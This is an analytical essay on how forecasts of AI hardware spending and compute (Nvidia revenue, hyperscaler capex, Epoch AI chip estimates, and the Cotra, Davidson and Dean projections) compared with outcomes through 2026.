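Between 2023 and 2025, forecasts of Nvidia's revenue, four or five companies' capex, and TSMC's sales ran low dozens of times. These misses were not independent tests, because one company's capex is another company's revenue.

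Nvidia's sales to its "Hyperscale" group were $60.1 billion in the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's count. Nvidia's group includes more than these four companies and its quarter ends later, so Nvidia received at most roughly 29 cents of each dollar they spent. If the four spent $10 billion more than analysts expected, up to about $3 billion of it would reappear as a surprise in Nvidia's revenue. Part of that money would then go to TSMC and the memory makers, where it could cause further surprises. A forecaster who counts each surprise as a separate success for AI hardware is counting the same spending decision several times.

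Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent observations. If *n* errors of equal variance all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, their average is only as informative as this many independent errors:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 surprises count as about 1.9 independent ones. Doubling the list to 60 would raise that only to 2.0. The 0.5 is an illustration rather than a measurement, but even at 0.2 the 30 surprises would count as fewer than five independent ones.

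The evidence is weaker still because the results were correlated over time. The 1 in 512 chance that all nine of Nvidia's guidance figures would be too low assumed independent quarters, and a single boom lasting years makes such a run much less surprising. The run is still decent evidence that Nvidia's guidance was cautious. But for estimating how often long-range hardware forecasts are too low, 2023 to 2025 is closer to one observation than to thirty.

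### When hardware forecasts were too high

One observation is weak evidence, so it helps to look at other periods. Nvidia missed its guidance badly the year before the boom. In May 2022 it forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter ending in July, which already allowed for losing about $500 million to the war in Ukraine and lockdowns in China. Analysts had expected $8.44 billion, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 2023 Earnings Hit $8.29B Quarterly Revenue Record*.

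Revenue was $6.70 billion, or 0.83 times the guidance and 0.79 times the analysts' earlier forecast. Nvidia reported that gaming revenue had dropped 44% in three months. It also expected charges of about $1.32 billion, mainly for inventory, because it had signed long-term purchase commitments during a severe component shortage. Its outlook for the following quarter was lower, at $5.90 billion, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Financial Results for Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Indicate Gaming Revenues Dropped*.

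Data center revenue rose slightly that quarter, which offset part of the decline. Gaming had been 44% of Nvidia's revenue. Data centers are now about 93%, so no other business is large enough to do the same for a similar drop there. A 44% fall from the latest quarter would remove $47 billion.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are also far larger now. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October 2026 quarter, so the products it sold cost it about $29 billion. Its $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than 13 quarters at that rate. If revenue reaches the roughly $740 billion that Nvidia's outlook implies for fiscal 2028, and the margin is 71–72% as in its latest quarterly guidance, they would cover a little under two years. Both estimates assume that all of the commitments are for products to sell. The commitments make rapid growth possible, but they would make a fall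 in demand much more expensive than it was in 2022.

The telecom equipment collapse of 2001 was worse. Cisco, the leading maker of internet networking equipment, had met or beaten analysts' earnings estimates for years. Its revenue was $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001, and it expected the next quarter to be about flat or slightly lower. Instead, revenue fell 30% to $4.73 billion, roughly 0.7 times the forecast. Cisco had built up stocks and committed to buying parts while components were scarce, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Many of its customers were young telecom companies that depended on borrowed money, some of it lent by equipment makers, and they stopped buying when they could no longer borrow.

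Nvidia's support for startups' borrowing is similar in kind, though its largest customers are far stronger than most telecom companies were in 2001. The estimate for 2026 spending is now above the $700 billion that Goldman Sachs calculated would match the late-1990s telecom peak, relative to the size of the economy. Past booms therefore give less reason than they did in 2025 to expect another upside surprise.

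A collapse in orders would cause less error in a forecast of total compute than in a forecast of Nvidia's revenue. Chips already installed would keep running, so total compute would grow more slowly but wouldn't fall by 30%. A projection for 2028 or 2030 could still be far too high if it assumed that purchases would keep doubling.

### Solar forecasts that stayed too low

The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts show that forecasts can stay too low for much longer than three years. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency's main scenario put the total at 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth to 2016 was about 40% a year. By the end of 2023, capacity was around 1,400 gigawatts, nearly six times the scenario's figure for 2030.

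The agency published new scenarios every year, and for much of the following decade they showed yearly installations levelling off near the latest figure, while actual installations kept rising. Analysts' forecasts for hyperscaler capex are similarly flat from 2027 to 2030. Annual updates evidently don't correct the error if each one updates the starting point but keeps the plateau.

This example shouldn't be relied on too heavily, for two reasons. First, the agency based its main scenario on existing government policies and did not present it as a prediction, so new subsidies would almost automatically make it too low. Analysts who forecast capex are trying to predict it, so their low forecasts can't be explained the same way. Second, solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s, which let buyers install far more for the same money. AI chips also provide more computing power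 per dollar with each generation, but hyperscalers have had to multiply their budgets as well, and growth that relies on bigger budgets can't continue as long.

The solar boom also hurt manufacturers. Q-Cells of Germany and the main unit of China's Suntech, both recently among the industry's largest companies, became insolvent in 2012 and 2013 as prices collapsed. Forecasts of solar capacity were too low in the same years that investors in those companies were much too optimistic about revenue. If competition or a glut pushed down AI chip prices, forecasts in dollars could likewise prove too high while forecasts in H100e proved too low.

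### Signs that forecasts have caught up

Forecasters have stopped expecting capex growth of 20%. The research firm TrendForce now expects capex at nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow 60% in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 50%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce still expects a marked slowdown from 2026, when it puts growth at 106%. Morgan Stanley argued in August 2026 that the $1.2 trillion consensus for 2027 might be too low and that spending could reach $1.4 trillion (Eastmoney's *大摩：全球云资本开支2027年料激增29% 算力饥渴下四大巨头产能全线告急* (2026)).

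Nvidia's results against short-range forecasts suggest that analysts had nearly caught up and then fell behind again. Data center revenue was within 1% of the consensus for two quarters in mid-2025. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that data center revenue in the October 2026 quarter was 5.6% above the consensus, at $107.6 billion against $101.87 billion. Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter was 3.9% above what analysts expected.

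The 2027 capex results will be a better test because analysts made those forecasts further ahead. If the companies covered by the $1.2 trillion consensus spend about $1.5 trillion, they will again have exceeded the forecast by about 25%. Spending within about 10% of the consensus would be the first good sign in the boom that year-ahead forecasts have caught up.

The pattern of revisions gives earlier evidence. If analysts use all the news, raising a forecast one quarter shouldn't make another increase the next quarter more likely, but so far it has. The four largest companies' combined spending plan for 2026 did fall in October, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion, but that was because capacity at Microsoft was late. The companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, so the new range implies fourth-quarter spending between 2% below and 7% above the third quarter's,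 after a 22% rise in the third quarter. If they spend much more than that, their plans were still too cautious in the last quarter of the year.

One large shortfall would end the run of low forecasts without showing that forecasters had improved. After several years of underestimates, an overestimate like Cisco's could bring the average error close to zero. Better evidence of improvement would be several years of smaller errors, some high and some low, in forecasts made at least twelve months ahead.

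## From money spent to computers running

Epoch AI estimates that spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose by 71% between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, while the number of chips fell by 3%. The chips' combined computing power nearly tripled.

### Units, price and performance

Revenue is the number of chips multiplied by their average price, and computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the average power of each. Between any two quarters, then:

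change in computing power = change in revenue ÷ change in price per chip × change in computing power per chip

Each change here is the later figure divided by the earlier one. Adding up the Nvidia models in Epoch AI's data gives the following split for calendar quarters.

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $23.1bn | $39.5bn | 1.71 |
| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
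| Average price | $21,700 | $38,300 | 1.77 |
| H100e per chip | 0.78 | 2.30 | 2.94 |
| Total H100e | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.85 |

Most of the change comes from Blackwell, the generation that replaced Hopper (the H100 and H200). A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s and costs 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as one H100. Nvidia sold no Blackwell chips in the earlier quarter, but they made up 86% of the chips it sold in the later one.

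The number of chips fell because sales to China fell. Nvidia sold about 274,000 H20 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 17,000 in the same quarter of 2025, after the US government required a licence to export them. Excluding the H20, unit sales rose 28%.

An H20 has only 15% of an H100's computing power by this measure, so losing those sales reduced Nvidia's revenue much more than the computing power it sold. Nvidia put its lost H20 sales in the quarter to July 2025 at $8.0 billion, or 18% of its guidance. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 a chip, that is about 670,000 chips. Together they have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, or 5% of the computing power Nvidia sold that spring.

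The 71% rise in spending is less certain than the rise in computing power. Epoch AI's table values every Hopper chip at $25,000 in both years. In a separate price analysis, Epoch AI used $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025, which would make the rise 56%. Nvidia's reported data center revenue, spread over the same calendar quarters, rose about 63%.

### How Epoch AI estimates the number of chips

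Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with Nvidia's "Compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment and has been 80–85% of data center revenue in recent years, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by a price range drawn from press and analyst reports.

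Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025, for example, was $11 billion. Most buyers chose a version called the GB200, for which Epoch AI's price range is $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 262,000 to 333,000 chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are only 2% apart, but Huang's figures imply about 8% more computing power because they include more Blackwell chips, which are much more powerful than Hopper chips.

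An 8% error is small next to the growth in these years, but larger than most of Nvidia's recent quarterly beats. So the estimates can show that computing power doubled or tripled, but not whether a 4% revenue beat meant 4% more computing power than expected.

Chips from companies other than Nvidia are harder to count. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Nvidia's B200 in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 298,000 to 404,000 chips. The interval for Google's new TPU v7 is proportionally wider, from 24,000 to 78,000, because Google publishes no sales figures and the estimate depends on what its supplier Broadcom discloses.

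### Growth in sales and in the total stock

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter, although the headline referred to total capacity.

A later estimate, dated 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The older figure of 3.3 a year averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. Over two years, 3.3 compounds to 10.9 and 2.5 to 6.3, so anyone who applied the older rate from 2024 would have overestimated quarterly sales two years later by 74%.

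Growth may have slowed further since then. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a pause in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by July 2026.

The total stock of chips grows at a different rate from quarterly or yearly sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply that the stock was about 6.7 million at the start of 2025 and that buyers added about 13.3 million during the year, compared with about 4.9 million in 2024.

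If additions grow another 2.5 times in 2026, they will total about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. That is close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

Slowdowns are also hard to see in the total stock. If additions in 2026 only matched those of 2025, the stock would still grow by 67%. A projection fitted to the total would still seem sound for a year or more after chip sales had stopped growing.

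Even the starting point depends on the date of the estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e, but its Nvidia figures ended in October 2025, so the total left out most of a record quarter.

### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because buyers were mostly paying similar prices for the same Hopper chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

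The next table combines those gains with the growth in chip spending, using constant 2025 dollars. Each figure is a multiple of the previous year's.

| Year | Chip spending | Computing power per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 1.63 | 1.91 | 3.1 |

Higher spending drove the growth in 2024, but better chips contributed more than spending in 2025. The 2024 figures are somewhat too high because Epoch AI has no 2023 data for Amazon, AMD or Huawei. The 2025 ratio of 3.1 is also above the 2.7 in Epoch AI's May newsletter, so these ratios are accurate to within perhaps 15%.

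Better chips increase compute, but they are a surprise only to a forecaster who didn't expect them. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so a forecaster writing in January 2025 knew roughly what it could do, and the unexpected compute that year came mainly from unexpected spending. A forecaster who had simply extended the flat trend of 2023 would have missed both the better chips and the higher spending.

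Part of the gain also comes from how Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips. It uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like the large one Nvidia charges its customers. When these chips make up a larger share of purchases, computing power per dollar rises even if no chip has improved.

Extrapolating from the 2025 gain would be risky. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations, or 32% a year. Some of the past improvement came from lower-precision arithmetic, and most of the easy gains from that are gone.

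### Dearer memory in 2026

In 2026, part of each capex increase began going to higher memory prices rather than extra computing power. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion capex outlook to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*.

Meta raised its 2026 spending range by $10 billion in the spring. Index.vn reports that Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the change to component costs, particularly memory. By October, Meta's plan was 1.12 times its January plan. If higher component costs account for the whole $10 billion, they explain two-thirds of the increase, and the ratio without them is 1.04.

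The effect is harder to measure for the hyperscalers as a group. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory will take about 30% of their capex in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*). Thirty percent of the $790 billion consensus is $237 billion. SemiAnalysis also expects the price of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to more than double during the year.

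If all of that memory had doubled in price, about $118 billion of the total would be inflation. The remaining $672 billion is 1.28 times the $527 billion that analysts forecast in December 2025, while the full total is 1.50 times the forecast. Higher memory prices could therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the excess over the forecast.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Analysts already expected some increase in prices, so less of the inflation was a surprise. In January 2026 they forecast rises of 54% to 116% for conventional DRAM at the three big producers, but only 1% to 22% for high-bandwidth memory, according to S&P Global (2026). On the other hand, server memory has become much more than twice as expensive. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) cites TrendForce figures showing a 64% rise in the second half of 2025 and a further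 rise of about 270%, which together would make it about six times as expensive.

In August 2026, TrendForce forecast that major cloud companies' total capex would grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their capex in 2025 was 100, spending on everything except memory would be 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. Memory spending would therefore rise in 2027 by slightly more than the entire increase in capex.

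The 47% is well above SemiAnalysis's 30% for the same year, so the firms must be counting differently, and the 2027 share should be treated with caution. Still, TrendForce (2026) expects the supply of server DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits, to grow by only 27% in 2027. Anyone who projects that 50% more capex will buy 50% more hardware needs to explain where the memory will come from.

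Memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Higher memory prices explain only part of this increase, because newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, according to Epoch AI.

### The lag between sale and use

In Epoch AI's reference case, the world had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were operating. The 16 million is the amount sold by the end of September, on the assumption that chips take one quarter to go into service. If they took two quarters, about 12 million would have been operating.

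The one-quarter assumption draws on statements by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it said this took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before a cloud company receives them, and CoreWeave's figure excludes that time. The figure also assumes that a building is available for the chips.

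Direct observation covers less than a quarter of the 16 million H100e. The sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 table of large data centers had roughly 3.8 million running at the end of 2025. The rest was in smaller sites or in large ones the table omits, and nobody outside the companies has counted it.

At least one major customer, OpenAI, did turn its purchases into running computers. It disclosed data center capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts this to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power capacity understates the growth in compute, since each gigawatt supported about 1.8 times as many H100e in 2025 as in 2023.

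As a rough estimate, unexpected spending accounts for just under 3 million of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers' capex that year was about 1.44 times what analysts had expected. If all chip purchases had been lower in the same proportion, buyers would have added about 4 million fewer H100e. In the reference case, roughly 30% of the year's chips were not yet running, so only about 70% of those 4 million count as operating.

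This is probably an upper estimate. Chips were scarce, and if the hyperscalers had bought fewer, other customers would have bought some of the rest. Chip spending also grew more slowly than capex in 2025, by 63% after inflation compared with 73%, which suggests that a growing share of capex went to buildings and power.

### Blackwell's delay in 2024

In May 2024 Huang told analysts that Blackwell shipments would start in Nvidia's second quarter and ramp up in the third, and that customers should have data centers running in the fourth (transcript in *Nvidia FY 2025 Q1 Results out*). He also promised "a lot of Blackwell revenue this year" (Fortune, 2024).

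In early August, press reports described technical problems and a delay of three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. Later that month, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask, one of the templates for printing circuits onto silicon, because too many chips were faulty. Finance chief Colette Kress said that only samples had shipped in the second quarter and gave a new timetable, with production ramping up in the fourth quarter, which began in late October (The Next Platform, 2024). Huang said the chip needed no functional changes, Quartz reports.

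The ramp was therefore one quarter later than Huang had said in May. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Nvidia had earlier promised only that shipments would begin in the second half of the year, and by that standard the ramp was not late.

Nvidia announced the problem in its July-quarter report. Its results beat the consensus that quarter and again in the October quarter. Customers who couldn't get Blackwell bought Hopper, and Epoch AI estimates that sales of H100 and H200 chips rose by 22% between the second and third calendar quarters, to 791,000.

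The GB200's delay reduced the computing power sold but not revenue, so revenue figures don't show this kind of delay. In late 2024, a dollar spent on the GB200 bought 1.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Hopper, based on Epoch AI's prices. Buyers spent $7.7 billion on the GB200 in the fourth quarter. If they could have spent that amount on it a quarter earlier, instead of on Hopper, the total computing power of AI chips sold in the third quarter would have been about 19% higher.

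Once the ramp began, it went faster than Nvidia had forecast. Kress had expected "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025, and the actual amount was $11 billion.

### Late buildings and a fast one

By 2025 some buyers had chips but nowhere to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that autumn that his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of finished buildings with power, and that chips could end up in inventory because he couldn't plug them in. He gave no number, so the remark confirms that one of Nvidia's largest customers had this problem, but not how big it was.

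Chips don't seem to have sat idle for lack of customers. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be odd if owners were struggling to find users.

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside developer was late with a data center. It also cut planned capex from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Press reports linked the delay to a site in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's table lists about 8,000 H100e at Denton at the end of May 2025, 40,000 at the end of December and 130,000 in late February 2026. Most of that capacity therefore arrived after 2025, the year in which CoreWeave had planned to earn money from the site.

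The revenue forecast fell by only 3%, even though the capex forecast fell by 40%. Equipment that arrives late in a year earns little before the year ends. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of a delay until the following year.

Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners, began with a campus in Abilene, Texas. In March 2025 the developer, Crusoe, expected to power the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and all eight by mid-2026. Epoch AI found no computing power operating there on 28 June 2025, and estimated 130,000 H100e by 26 September and 250,000 by 24 December. In June 2026 it expected the campus to reach its full capacity of 1.0 million H100e that November.

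That puts the first buildings up to three months behind Crusoe's date and the whole campus about four. Some of the gap is installation time, because a building can have power weeks before its chips are running. Crusoe's date was for power, so a forecaster who used it as the date for running chips would have been too early even if Crusoe had met it.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was much faster. The company says outsiders told it that Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, would take 24 months to build. It finished the first phase in 122 days, and according to Epoch AI, the cluster reached its full 100,000 H100e on 2 September 2024. xAI moved into an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines, so it did not have to wait for a new building or a full grid connection.

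Colossus also shows how much a measured build time depends on the starting date. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. In Epoch AI's data, the site went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e between 2 September 2024 and 17 February 2025, or 168 days. Both figures could be right if work on the second half started well after the first half opened.

Few developers can copy this approach, because suitable empty factories are rare and many companies now want the same turbines. But Colossus shows that the usual schedule for a data center is not a physical limit. Applying the average delay to every site would have given a badly wrong forecast for the largest AI cluster of 2024.

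### How shipments beat forecasts while projects run late

Analysts forecast total chip shipments, while developers forecast when their own sites will open. Suppose developers announce ten sites for next year, each with room for 100,000 H100e. An analyst expects chip makers to ship too few chips to fill them and forecasts 600,000 H100e. Chip makers then ship 700,000, exceeding the analyst's forecast, even though four of the sites slip into the following year.

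Shipments are 17% above the analyst's forecast, but 40% of the sites missed their dates. The six finished sites can hold only 600,000 H100e, so the other 100,000 shipped go into storage. That year's operating compute therefore matches the analyst's forecast exactly but falls 40% short of the developers' plans.

If one customer's building is late, Nvidia can sell the chips to another customer, so total operating compute stays the same as long as someone has spare powered space. In 2023 and 2024, when chips and their packaging were the main limit, a late building mostly changed who got the chips. Nadella's remark suggests that by late 2025 some companies were running out of powered space, and from that point a late building could reduce the total.

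A steady delay also does not show up in growth rates. If every chip goes into service three months after its sale, operating compute grows as fast as the stock of chips sold did three months earlier, but stays at a lower level. Only a change in the delay affects growth. If the delay had lengthened from one quarter to two during 2025, operating compute would have ended the year at 12 million H100e instead of 16 million, with no change in Nvidia's revenue.

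The published evidence doesn't settle whether the lag between spending money and running computers grew or shrank. CoreWeave's installation time fell from months to weeks during 2025, while Microsoft was waiting for buildings.

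## How earlier compute projections fared

A forecaster who applies a slippage discount assumes that the projection is about right apart from delays. That assumption was wrong for analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler capex, which were at least 25% too low a year ahead. But few compute projections start from those forecasts. Most extend past growth in computing power or estimate how many chips factories can make. Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson, Romeo Dean and Epoch AI are old enough to compare with events, although Epoch AI's runs to 2030 and so allows only an early check.

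### Cotra's and Davidson's training runs

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Her report estimates how much computation this would take, largely by comparison with the human brain. Its compute projection multiplies the projected cost of the largest training run by the number of arithmetic operations a dollar will buy. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant maker Open Philanthropy kept this structure and added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

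Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) discusses John Crox's 2025 report card on Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. The report card compares the forecasts' yearly growth rates with data from Epoch AI. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of an operation but ignored the length of training runs.

Epoch AI has measured how much that omission matters. Among the largest models since 2018, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip 1.41 times and the length of the run 1.53 times. Multiplying them gives the growth in computation per run:

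1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 = 3.6

Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6 times a year as well, but that figure includes better algorithms, to which they gave a factor of 1.3. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8 for computation alone. (Algorithms in fact improved about threefold a year, and Alexander blames this for most of the error in Cotra's AGI date, but it has no bearing on hardware.)

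Over five years, the difference between 2.8 and 3.6 compounds to a factor of 3.7, and training runs reached the forecasters' five-year level in about four years. But the size of the miss depends heavily on how one measures actual growth. Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same group of models is higher than the product of the three components, because some models lack data on chips or training time. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of roughly 5 times a year.

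| Measure of actual growth | Growth a year | Growth over five years | Ratio to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips × speed × length of run | 3.6 | 605 | 3.7 |
| Direct trend for the largest models since 2018 | 4.2 | 1,260 | 7.7 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 3,125 | 19 |

The forecast is uncertain too. In the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, world output grows 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips grows 19% a year, and the share of computing power used for training grows 55% a year. Together these make spending on training grow 1.9-fold a year, while hardware improves only slowly. Compared with actual growth of 3.6-fold a year, that would leave a gap of about 24-fold after five years, before any gain from better hardware.

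Cotra's projection for 2025, by contrast, was close. The report's central assumptions were that the largest training run that year would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars and that each dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 model of July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.25 times as many.

A single yearly growth rate hides this success, because Cotra expected spending to climb steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. From 2025, spending in the model doubles every two years and the price of an operation halves every two and a half, so compute for the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. If it instead kept growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the projection would fall behind by a further factor of 27 by 2030, so most of any error in Cotra's compute projection would come after 2025.

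### Longer runs need no extra chips

More and faster chips, not counting longer training runs, account for growth of 2.4 times a year, less than the 2.8 that Cotra and Davidson expected. Over five years, the computers used for the largest runs became about 76 times as fast, while the forecast implied 163 times. On the report card's figures, the two forecasters overestimated hardware growth and underestimated how long developers would spend training one model.

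One could also describe this error as a mistake about spending, because a run that lasts 50% longer on the same chips costs about 50% more, and Cotra's model counts all the dollars spent on a run. On that count, spending per run grew by a factor of 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6 a year, faster than Davidson's default settings allowed. Either way, the extra computation came from using chips for longer, so nobody could have predicted it from Nvidia's or TSMC's results.

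Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes no economic sense, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

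Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, made the more general criticism that Cotra treated key quantities, such as the time the price of computation takes to halve, as single numbers when they should have been ranges. Small uncertainties in growth compound quickly. If a quantity grows by a factor of 2 to 4 each year, after five years it will have grown by a factor of 32 to 1,024.

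### Dean's forecast for AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and surpasses people at everything else by the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied its hardware assumptions, which are based on an examination of the supply chain. It forecasts all AI chips in the world, whereas Cotra and Davidson forecast only the largest training run.

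Dean first estimated how much faster chips would become. Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in 2026, would be about six times as fast as the H100 but would contain about 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of silicon would therefore grow by a factor of 2.5 over three years, or 1.35 a year, which matched the historical trend.

Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit how much silicon could be produced. TSMC had announced plans to expand its packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026. The press reported that capacity had grown by a factor of 2.5 in 2024, so Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and raised the rate to 2. But newer chips are harder to manufacture, with more defective units and more time lost to changing production lines, so Dean divided the rate by 1.2 to get about 1.65. Dean applied the same reasoning to memory, raising SK Hynix's projected growth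 factor of 1.6 to 2 and then cutting it to 1.65.

Dean's model corrects a supplier's plan for both kinds of error, and the two corrections almost cancel out. The next table shows the effect each would have had alone, starting from Dean's estimate that chip makers produced 5 million H100e in 2024.

| Corrections to the announced plan | Packaging growth a year | Growth in H100e produced a year | Production in 2027 (million H100e) |
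|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.2 | 50 |
| Upward only | 2.0 | 2.7 | 98 |
| Downward only | 1.33 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Both | 1.65 | 2.2 | 55 |

Dean's published figure for 2027 is slightly higher, at 60 million, because it includes an expected surge in specialised chips that year. Making only one of the corrections would have given about double or half the combined result.

Neither correction rests on much evidence. The upward one relies mainly on a single good year, and Dean cites no data for the factor of 1.2. Still, the result looks reasonable for 2025, when TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging rose by about 70%, close to Dean's 65%. Revenue is only a rough guide to capacity, though.

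The downward correction also covers only problems inside the factory. Dean calculated how much power the chips would need (15 gigawatts in 2025 and 62 in 2027) but didn't lower the forecast to account for data centers opening late. A forecaster could therefore apply a slippage discount to the forecast without counting those delays twice.

### Eighteen million chips, or twenty, or sixteen

Dean predicted that 18 million H100e would be available at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI text reposted as *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through that date at 20.2 million, or 1.12 times the forecast. But if "available" means installed and running, the better comparison is with the roughly 16 million operating in Epoch AI's reference case, or 0.89 times the forecast.

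The two sources also define an H100e differently. Dean uses Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Epoch AI compares peak speeds for 8-bit numbers. The results agree for most AI chips, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. But an older chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for twice as much under Dean's definition as under Epoch AI's.

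Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. That excludes Nvidia's H20, which has 15% of it, but a million H20s would add only 150,000 H100e. Differences like these could plausibly explain a few percent of the gap, so a ratio of 1.12 is not clearly different from a correct forecast.

Dean did worse on growth, which is a harder test. The forecast has the stock of chips rising 2.1-fold during 2025, from 8.5 million to 18 million. Epoch AI's estimates imply a threefold rise, from about 6.7 million. By Epoch AI's count, Dean started too high and added too little, so the two errors partly cancelled in the year-end total. Chip makers sold about 13.3 million H100e that year, 1.21 times the 11 million Dean expected them to produce.

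The gap has probably widened in 2026. Dean forecast a stock of 40 million H100e by the end of the year. If the actual stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it will reach about 53 million, 1.31 times the forecast. More than half of Dean's projected growth is still to come in 2027, when production is supposed to reach 60 million H100e.

Dean seems to have misjudged which part of the supply chain would run short. He thought a shortage of processor wafers was very unlikely within three years and would slow growth only after 2027, but wafers were already scarce by January 2026. The total for 2025 could still come out near the forecast because packaging and memory were also scarce. The mistake matters more for 2027 because new wafer factories take longer to build than packaging lines.

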